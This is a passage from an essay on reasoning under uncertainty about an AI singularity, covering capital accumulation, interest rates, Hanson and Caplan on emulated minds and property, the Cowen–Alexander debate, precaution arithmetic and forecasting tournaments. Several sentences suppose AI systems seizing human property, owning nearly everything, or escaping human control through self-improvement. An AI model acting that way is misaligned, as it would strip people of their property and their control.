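At 5 per cent the first saver ends up with 1.6 times as much as the second, and at 30 per cent with nearly 12 times as much. Someone who started with nothing and could no longer earn a useful wage would never catch up. Trammell and Patel therefore advise anyone who cares about their future place in the distribution to start accumulating capital as early as possible. They don't recommend relying on a house, because an ordinary family home in Kansas City doesn't help build robots. They prefer young private companies and bold bets, but warn that a small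 investor who follows this advice "will probably go bust".

Musk could also be right, because he was talking about how much people will have, while Trammell and Patel are mostly talking about shares of the total. A person with a millionth of the average fortune might still live better than anyone does today. Whether she should save would then depend on whether she minds being relatively poor and whether the very rich would use their wealth to take what others have.

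Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, separates two claims by other writers: that labour's share of income will go to zero, and that only a global tax on capital could then prevent extreme inequality. A saver can ignore the second claim, and the first doesn't have to be entirely true to give her a reason to own capital. She would still be glad to own some if capital's share of income only doubled.

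### Reading the future from interest rates

If a boom or a catastrophe were near, people who lend money for decades should already be behaving differently. Economists describe the connection with a formula known as the Ramsey rule:

r = δ + θg

Here r is the real (after-inflation) interest rate, and g is the growth rate of consumption. δ measures impatience, the rate at which people discount the future just for being later. θ measures how quickly an extra pound loses value to people as they get richer. If θ is 1, an extra pound is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much.

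The reasoning behind the rule is simple. People who expect to be much richer next year have little reason to save, since they would be giving up a pound when they are poor to get it back when they are rich. They would sooner borrow. Lenders can therefore demand a high rate. With δ = 1 per cent, θ = 1 and ordinary growth of 2 per cent, r is 3 per cent. If advanced AI raised growth to 30 per cent a year,

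r = 1 + 1 × 30 = 31 per cent

The prospect of extinction raises δ. If everyone has a 5 per cent chance of dying each year, people are less willing to wait for their money, and the interest rate rises by about five percentage points.

In January 2023 Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used this reasoning in a post called *AGI and the EMH* (the efficient-market hypothesis, or EMH, holds that market prices reflect what investors know). They argued that interest rates should rise if investors expect advanced AI, whether it would bring rapid growth or kill everyone. But real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or the markets were badly wrong. They later set out the theory in a paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023).

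The inference is ingenious because it replaces one person's guess with the guesses of people who lose money if they are mistaken. But it is weaker than it looks when traders are unsure. Suppose they think that growth will stay at 2 per cent for 20 years and may then jump to 30 per cent for the next ten. With the same δ and θ, the rate on a 30-year loan depends as follows on how likely they think the jump is:

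| Chance of the boom | Real interest rate on a 30-year loan |
|---|---|
| 0 per cent | 3.0 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 3.3 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 5.1 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 9.2 per cent |
| 100 per cent | 12.3 per cent |

As a boom becomes more likely, the interest rate rises slowly at first because a lender cares most about the future without a boom, when she would be poorer and each pound repaid would matter more to her. Low rates in 2023 were therefore good evidence that traders did not confidently expect a boom by the 2040s, but a one-in-ten chance would have been hard to detect from those rates. They also don't reflect anything traders learned after 2023.

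Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" is not really one thing. Topher Hallquist, a reader of Caplan's review, illustrated the difficulty by imagining a world in 2116 where average income buys about eight times as much basic food as it does now (growth of a little over 2 per cent a year) and a robot butler costs no more than a washing machine. He asked whether this would be eightfold growth or something much more dramatic. There may be no correct answer, in which case g in the Ramsey rule has no definite value.

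New goods could even reverse the argument. If people expect that in 30 years they will be able to buy a treatment that adds decades to their lives, a pound may be worth more to them after the boom than before it. They would then save more, and interest rates could fall.

People might also save to gain an advantage over others. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025), households expect that those who are wealthier when the technology arrives will control more of the machines, so they compete to accumulate wealth beforehand. In this model, one-year interest rates rise to between 10 and 16 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent without the competition. Interest rates could therefore rise for reasons that have little to do with how much wealth people expect to have.

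### Who owns the machines?

All these calculations assume that a person who owns something before the change will still own it afterwards. A lender must believe that a court will make the borrower repay. A pensioner needs a register that lists the shares as hers, and someone willing to exchange food for them. Hanson's comfortable retirees depend on the same arrangements.

He argues that they could last because ems would rely on the same legal and financial system as humans, and might hesitate to threaten it by robbing them. A similar concern is part of why we don't kill today's pensioners and take their savings. He admits that the comparison is imperfect, since workers today expect to retire and no em expects to become human.

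Caplan replied that an arrangement that is safe for a generation of ems may be very unsafe for humans, because ems live so fast. If each generation of ems had a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human property, he put the chance in a human year at about 40 per cent. His figure requires about a hundred em generations a year. At Hanson's typical speed, a human year contains a thousand em years, or about 40 generations of 25 years, which makes the chance 1 − 0.995⁴⁰, or 18 per cent. That is still a terrible risk for somebody planning a 20-year retirement. Hanson answered that he had offered only "a reasonable hope", and could say little about what would happen after the first year or two.

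How much humans would own depends almost entirely on the legal status of the machines.

| Status of ems | Human share of wealth |
|---|---|
| Slaves who can own nothing (Caplan) | 100 per cent |
| Persons who respect existing property (Hanson) | Falls over time, while total human wealth rises fast |
| Persons who seize what humans own (Caplan's warning) | Close to zero |

The technology is the same in all three rows. We can use economics to predict what each set of laws would lead to, but not to determine which laws there will be.

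Trammell and Patel acknowledge that keeping private property in an automated world would be a political choice, and that a state could own all the capital and still let AI managers compete, which is close to what Lange proposed to Mises. They think voters could keep control even when nobody needed their work, because the ability to cause destruction can also be a source of real power. One of their readers objected that an engineered virus threatens people much more than it threatens a state run by machines. The same reader expected AIs to end up owning nearly everything, because they would understand new kinds of investment before humans did. Another doubted that "wealth" would mean the same thing before and after a singularity. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that economic arguments about AI often depend on assumptions that their authors have neither stated nor noticed.

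Savers have lost their property after much smaller changes than a singularity. Before the First World War, many French families put their savings into Russian government and railway bonds, which paid steady interest and seemed very safe. In 1918 the Bolsheviks cancelled the debt. To foresee the loss, the families would have needed to predict who was going to govern Russia, not just understand interest rates and the prospects of Russian railways.

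## What follows from not knowing: the dispute since 2023

People who cannot foresee a change still have to decide what to do about it. Before 1914, French savers could not have known who would govern Russia in 1918, but they could have kept some of their money out of Russian bonds. Since 2023, writers on AI have argued about which decisions this kind of ignorance supports.

### Radical agnosticism

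Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University like Hanson and Caplan, published *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* on Marginal Revolution in March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. He wrote that nearly all living Americans had known only a world dominated by their country and undisturbed by radical new technology. He called this a bubble "outside of history" and expected AI to burst it.

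Cowen argued that nobody at the beginning of printing or fossil fuel use had any real idea of the changes they would bring, and concluded that nobody can predict the medium-term or long-term effects of AI either. He recommended "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as unlikely. Human extinction is one such scenario, and he found it no more impressive than the others.

He also gave a reason to distrust gloomy forecasts in particular. He argued that people who reason about the future from scratch will talk themselves into pessimism, because describing the end of the world takes a sentence and describing how a changed world would work takes a long book. This is a fair warning about how people argue. But destruction may be easy to describe because it is easy to bring about, just as there are many ways to break a vase and hardly any to mend one. If so, it is reasonable to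 worry about it.

Cowen's advice was to "take the plunge" and develop AI. He supported work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and had helped to fund some. He was less agnostic than he sounded, since he expected the good to outweigh the bad considerably and thought that American leadership in AI might prolong American power. He could say that these are broad expectations and not specific scenarios, but the prediction that people will lose control of the machines is about as broad.

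Three years later, Cowen had similar doubts about his own subject. New Savanna's *Tyler Cowen has thrown in the towel* (2026) describes his monograph on marginalism, the branch of economics that explains prices by the value of one more loaf or one more hour of work. In the monograph, Cowen laments that the intuitions economists drew from marginalism no longer seem to work. This claim is easier to examine than radical agnosticism because it concerns one group's common sense and indicates where to look for failures.

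### What people expected of the printing press

Johannes Gutenberg finished printing his Bible in Mainz in about 1455. By the 1480s the archbishop of Mainz, Berthold von Henneberg, wanted to approve German translations of books before anyone printed them, because he feared that uneducated readers would misunderstand sacred subjects. Martin Luther published his German New Testament in 1522, and within a few years the Church had lost much of Germany. Berthold hadn't predicted Luther, but he had a good idea of the danger that printing religious books in German posed to the Church.

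Others made worse predictions. In 1492 the abbot Johannes Trithemius urged monks to keep copying books by hand, because writing on parchment would last a thousand years and a printed paper book two hundred at most. Many paper books from his time are still legible after five hundred years. The English Protestant John Foxe, writing a little over a century after Gutenberg's Bible, thought that either the pope would have to abolish printing or printing would eventually get rid of the pope, but both printing and the papacy have survived.

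People foresaw that cheap books would spread heresy, though they exaggerated or underestimated how far it would go. It is much harder to find anyone in the fifteenth century who expected the press to help bring about modern science. Cowen is right about the late effects but too sweeping about the early ones. He allows that people can predict the short term, "albeit imperfectly", and this concession matters because many who fear advanced AI expect the disaster to come early. If they are right about the timing, the archbishop is a better precedent for them than Foxe.

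Another weakness of the example, as support for going ahead, is that it leaves out the judgment of the people whom printing harmed. Cowen mentions the wars of religion among the consequences of printing, and says that anybody replaying history would still take the press "in a heartbeat". That is probably true of people today, who have the benefits of printing. But some of its unforeseen effects killed a great many people, who never got to weigh that harm against benefits such as Newton's work.

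### Does ignorance make us safe?

Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who had reviewed Hanson's book about emulated minds, answered Cowen within days. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, published on Astral Codex Ten, he reduced Cowen's argument to the claim that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. He looked for a better version of the argument and tested his attempts on an imaginary case in which astronomers have seen a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching the earth.

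A forecast based on past events depends on which events the forecaster counts. Cowen may have meant that AI probably won't kill all of humanity because hardly anything has ever threatened to. The same reasoning would make an alien starship seem safe, since none has ever killed anyone. Alexander points out that none of the hundred or so major inventions since farming killed everyone, which suggests a risk near zero. One could equally count the dozen or so times that a more intelligent species followed a less intelligent one, such as *Homo erectus* after *Homo habilis*. By his account, the newcomers wiped out their predecessors every time, which suggests a risk near 100 per cent. The second comparison is rough, since *Homo habilis* did not build its successor. But a forecaster has to argue for one comparison over the other, and Alexander says Cowen hadn't.

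Having many possible futures doesn't make each one unlikely. The aliens might want to study us, convert us to their religion or buy uranium. If a forecaster lists a hundred such possibilities and treats them as equally likely, the chance that the aliens want to kill us is 1 per cent. Adding another hundred to the list would halve that figure without making the ship any less dangerous.

Alexander also suggested that Cowen treated an unproven danger as no danger. He compared this to the early weeks of the coronavirus, when doctors said there was no evidence that it passed between people, but nobody had yet studied the question.

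These points count against the argument Alexander describes, but the rule he proposes instead is not much better. He says that someone totally uncertain about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic", should give it a probability of 50 per cent. If they then learn that every bloxor is greeblic, snorfic or plain, but still have no idea which, the same reasoning gives the statement a probability of one third. The answer depends on how they divide up the possibilities, which is the same problem he had just found with counting the aliens' motives. A rule about ignorance could not have produced his own estimate that AI had a 33 per cent chance of causing human extinction, which he reached by thinking about the question for a long time.

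Cowen called Alexander's account a "gross misrepresentation". In Marginal Revolution's *Thursday assorted links* (2023), he said that Alexander had ignored his critical point, that "this is all happening anyway", and had left out China, Hayek and "Knightian uncertainty". The economist Frank Knight distinguished risks with known odds, as in roulette, from uncertainty that nobody can turn into odds. Alexander replied, and mentioned in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 270* that they were partly arguing about whether he had misunderstood the original post.

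He probably had, at least in part. On the fairest reading, Cowen claims only that there is no safe alternative to developing AI. He thinks the stable world of the last few decades is ending whatever Americans do, and a country that stopped developing AI would still face unknown dangers, including other countries' AI. If the outcome of every option is unknown, one may as well choose the option with some known benefits.

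This is a respectable argument, but its main premise is itself a forecast. Cowen's "happening anyway" is a very confident claim about what governments and companies will do over many years. Bostrom pointed out in 1998 that anyone who could predict nothing would have no reason to act at all. His point applies to plunging too. Cowen's argument also barely covers the options between stopping and plunging, such as going ahead more carefully.

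### A precaution that costs 1

Suppose a precaution costs 1 and would prevent a loss of 20. If the chance of the loss is *p*, then doing without the precaution means an expected loss of 20*p*, so the precaution is worth taking when

20*p* > 1, or *p* > 5 per cent

| Chance of the loss | Expected loss without the precaution | Net gain from taking it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| 5 per cent | 1 | 0 |
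| 10 per cent | 2 | 1 |
| 33 per cent | 6.6 | 5.6 |
| 50 per cent | 10 | 9 |

Alexander asked whether Cowen's phrase "distant possibility" meant 33 per cent, the 5 to 10 per cent that a survey suggested was typical of AI researchers, or 1 per cent. The difference matters because the table shows that the precaution is well worth the money at 33 per cent but a waste at 1 per cent, and the phrase could mean either.

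Now suppose that a woman has looked at all the evidence and can say only that the chance is between 1 and 50 per cent. Philosophers represent her opinion by the whole range, which they call an *imprecise probability*, because no single number in it seems better supported than its neighbours. She should refuse the precaution if the chance is 1 per cent and take it if the chance is 50 per cent. If she waits until the same choice is right for every number in the range, she will never decide, and in practice she will go without the precaution.

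She could adopt a more cautious rule and judge each option by its worst expected result in the range. The worst expected loss is 10 without the precaution and 1 with it, so she takes the precaution. Or she could compare how much she might regret each choice. Taking the precaution leaves her worse off by 0.8 if the chance was really 1 per cent, while refusing it leaves her worse off by 9 if the chance was 50 per cent, so this rule also favours the precaution.

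The case for this precaution depends on its being harmless, and Cowen doubts that real precautions are. Suppose that it removes the original danger but creates another of the same size, perhaps by handing the lead in AI to a less careful country. If she knows only that the chance of the new danger is also between 1 and 50 per cent, the worst expected loss is 1 + 10, or 11, with the precaution and only 10 without it. Under the cautious rule, she should now skip the precaution. The two unknown dangers cancel out, leaving only the known loss from taking the precaution, which is very close to Cowen's argument about the fog. But the dangers cancel only because the two ranges are the same, and that is a substantial claim about AI and China that ignorance alone can't justify.

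A rough estimate is often enough to decide. If the loss were 1,000 instead of 20, the precaution would be worth taking at any chance above 0.1 per cent. Her whole range, from 1 to 50 per cent, is above that, so she could act without narrowing it. Someone who can't say how likely a danger is should therefore first work out the lowest chance that would justify the precaution. If that chance falls outside her range, she can stop estimating.

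### Acting on a best guess

When it falls inside the range, many people would tell her to settle on a best guess, because she can't avoid choosing and her choices will look as if she had a number in mind anyway. If she would give up 0.5 for the precaution but not 1, she is behaving as though the chance were between 2.5 and 5 per cent, and she might as well ask herself whether she believes that.

The philosopher Adam Elga made a sharper argument against ranges in 2010, which can be adapted to this example. Somebody offers the woman a bet that pays her 20 if the loss happens and costs her 1 if it doesn't. If the chance of loss is 1 per cent, this is a bad bet, so she may turn it down. He then offers her another that pays her 2 if the loss doesn't happen and costs her 19 if it does. If the chance is 50 per cent, this is a terrible bet, so she may turn it down too. But together the two bets would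 have given her a profit of 1 whatever happened. A person with any single probability would have accepted at least one of them. Defenders of ranges can reply that she should consider the two offers together, which is good advice if she knows the second is coming.

*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* argues more generally that nobody can refute a radical sceptic who doubts that the past is any guide to the future, and that we don't need to. It is enough if we can reasonably keep our beliefs after hearing the sceptic out, and then bet on our best chance of being right. Hume's commuter does roughly this when she catches her train. The argument is less help to somebody who hears the doubts about common sense after a singularity and finds that some of her beliefs really have lost their support.

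A best guess can also depend on arithmetic that is hard to defend. The midpoint between 1 and 50 per cent is 25.5 per cent if she measures by subtraction, but about 7 per cent if she measures by ratio, because 7 is seven times 1 and 50 is about seven times 7. Either figure justifies the precaution. But if the bottom of her range had been 0.1 per cent, the midpoint by ratio would have been about 2.2 per cent and she would have refused the precaution, even though 0.1 and 1 per cent may have felt much the same to her.

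None of these methods deals properly with outcomes that nobody has thought of. The woman's calculation contains one danger and one precaution. She can add a line for "something else" and sometimes estimate its probability. An engineering firm that reviewed 100 late projects, for example, might find that 40 were late for reasons missing from its list of risks. It could then expect unlisted causes to account for about 40 per cent of future late projects. But it couldn't say how long those delays would last, and there are no earlier singularities on which to base even this kind of estimate. People often leave out unlisted outcomes on the assumption that the good and bad ones will balance. That is reasonable for some purposes, but if the Crow elders had done it, they would have left out most of what later mattered to their grandchildren.

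People can still prepare for a surprise without knowing what it will be. Savings, spare food and reversible decisions help in many kinds of trouble, including kinds nobody has foreseen. But savings are useless if the surprise destroys money, and spare food is useless if people no longer need to eat, so anyone who prepares this way is still assuming that some things will stay the same.

### Forecasting a gold medal

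Caplan and Cowen both use history to discourage bold predictions about AI. Expecting things to continue much as before is a good habit in most subjects, and since 2022 it has had a fair test on AI.

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for a contest on long-term threats to humanity. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, some were experts on the threats and others were "superforecasters", people with proven forecasting records. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments, partly to see whether people who disagreed could change one another's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers.

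Four of these were about what AI could do, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the average probability each group had given to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 2.3 per cent | 8.6 per cent |
| Score on MATH (school competition problems) | 9.3 per cent | 21.4 per cent |
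| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2 per cent | 25 per cent |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1 per cent | 43.5 per cent |

The superforecasters missed badly on the Olympiad result, since an event with a 2.3 per cent chance should happen about once in 43 tries. Worse, they erred in the same direction on all four questions. But the questions are closely related, so anyone who misjudged the pace of AI on one was likely to misjudge it on the others.

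AI kept improving at mathematics after the Olympiad. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, recalls that the models of 2023 could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In the autumn of 2026, one of their successors took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the flow of fluids. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a million-dollar prize. In November, Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven.

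Yet expecting continuity worked well in the tournament as a whole. Individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that nothing would change, or one that current trends would continue. Both rules had an advantage because many questions concerned rare events that didn't occur or quantities that change slowly. Forecasters also expected too much progress in green technology, so the Olympiad result doesn't justify always betting on the more dramatic outcome. They predicted that a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 to $4.50 in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Plants that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the experts' median forecast was 0.60 million.

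A forecaster who expects continuity may miss every AI milestone or predict them, depending on whether they expect AI's score to stay the same or to keep improving at the same rate. An economist of 1800 who had extended the recent rise in coal output would likewise have made better predictions than Ricardo without any theory of growth. But in both cases the forecaster has to know which trend to extend, and for how long.

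All of this concerns the approach to a singularity. A question about the Olympiad has a clear answer because the Olympiad still exists, with the same sort of problems and human judges. The tournament also included questions about extinction, but if humanity did go extinct, nobody would be left to score the forecasts. One question for 2030 is whether Nick Bostrom will say that artificial general intelligence exists; superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and experts 9 per cent. Naming a judge works well for settling what a vague term means, as long as the judge is still around and the term still seems worth arguing about.

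So far, accuracy on the near-term questions hasn't shown whom to believe about the distant ones. The institute found that the people who forecast best up to 2025 held no distinctive views on the risks up to 2100, with all the correlations close to zero. The experts were less wrong about the Olympiad, but that gives little reason to adopt their opinion on extinction.

### Normal technology

Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, have given the most developed case for continuity. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they treat AI as a technology like electricity or the internet rather than as something like a separate species. Many readers misunderstood "normal", and their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) begins with a section headed "Normal doesn't mean mundane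 or predictable". They expect changes on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, but think these will take time because people have to turn an invention into products and then reorganise their work around them.

They also argue against trying to predict too far ahead. In a passage quoted by Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, they compare the present to the dawn of the Industrial Revolution, when it would have been useful to think about what an industrial world would be like but "futile to try to predict electricity or computers". If superintelligence ever comes, they say, people will be better able to prepare for it then.

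This fits the record of the classical economists quite well, but it also assumes that there will be time to prepare. The British had several generations during industrialisation to notice that Ricardo was wrong. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes this assumption, denying that advanced AI would spread slowly or that its progress has strict speed limits.

The earlier example shows the value of waiting. Suppose the woman now thinks the chance of the loss is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 50 per cent. If she has to decide today, she pays 1 for the precaution. If she can find out first, half the time she pays 1, and half the time she skips the precaution and has an expected loss of 0.2. The average is 0.6, so the information is worth up to 0.4 to her, provided it arrives before the loss. Narayanan and Kapoor accordingly argue in *AI as Normal Technology*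 that governments should make reducing uncertainty a major goal and rely on resilience against catastrophes.

In a July 2026 lecture to AI researchers in Seoul, *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), Narayanan said openly that the framework is correct "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, such as AI that improves itself. He didn't expect any single laboratory achievement to put everyone out of work. In a later note he cited software as a precedent. At many companies AI now writes nearly all the code, but programmers still have jobs because somebody has to do the work that falls between tasks and can't be specified as one. He treats a closed loop, in which AI builds its successor without people, as a different case where humans could lose control.

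Narayanan disagrees with Vinge less than one would expect from the titles. He trusts ordinary reasoning about technology up to the point where machines take over their own improvement, and claims little about how well it works afterwards.

### Gentle or sudden

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was bolder in describing life after the singularity. In his essay *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), he wrote that "we are past the event horizon". He predicted that in the 2030s people would still love their families, play games and swim in lakes, though in other important ways life would be wildly different from anything before. He expected the singularity to happen "bit by bit", with each wonder soon becoming routine.

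Vinge would have found this use of the event horizon odd, but it fits the physics better than his own, because an astronaut falling across the horizon notices nothing. Altman also predicted that 2026 would probably bring AI systems that could work out new insights, and the mathematicians can confirm that it did. His forecast about lakes is harder to assess. It depends on evolution's effects outlasting their cause, which even Yudkowsky conceded they do, and on whoever controls the future leaving the lakes intact, which Altman hopes for but does little to argue for. He runs a company that sells the technology, so he has an obvious interest in the singularity being gentle.

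Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. On 13 November he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Mathematics changed his mind. Patel concedes the philosopher Toby Ord's point that there is very little evidence so far of AI asking deep new questions, but he thinks AI research needs such questions less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, whereas a company that trains AI mostly wants to know which recipe works, so a machine that tirelessly tries recipes would be extremely valuable.

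Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Patel addressed a reader's complaint that nobody who used AI in a real job would believe this. He agreed that current systems cannot do all office work, and said he had spent much of the past year and a half arguing the same point.

At the end of November, Patel interviewed two people who disagreed about the timing (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026). Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI research will speed itself up enormously within three years, using only the computers already available. His median date for the full automation of work is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance of such an acceleration above 50 per cent and expects superintelligence in 2027. They agreed that this gap was not very important, because on either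 view the world needs a plan and doesn't have one.

Whether the gap between Erdil's and Kokotajlo's estimates matters depends on what a precaution costs. Their figures are for an explosion, which need not end badly. If a quarter of explosions did, Erdil's estimate would imply a 2.5 to 5 per cent chance of disaster, and Kokotajlo's at least 12.5 per cent. If a precaution costs a twentieth of what it would save, Kokotajlo should take it and Erdil should hesitate. If it costs a hundredth, both should take it, as should anyone else who puts the chance of disaster above 1 per cent.
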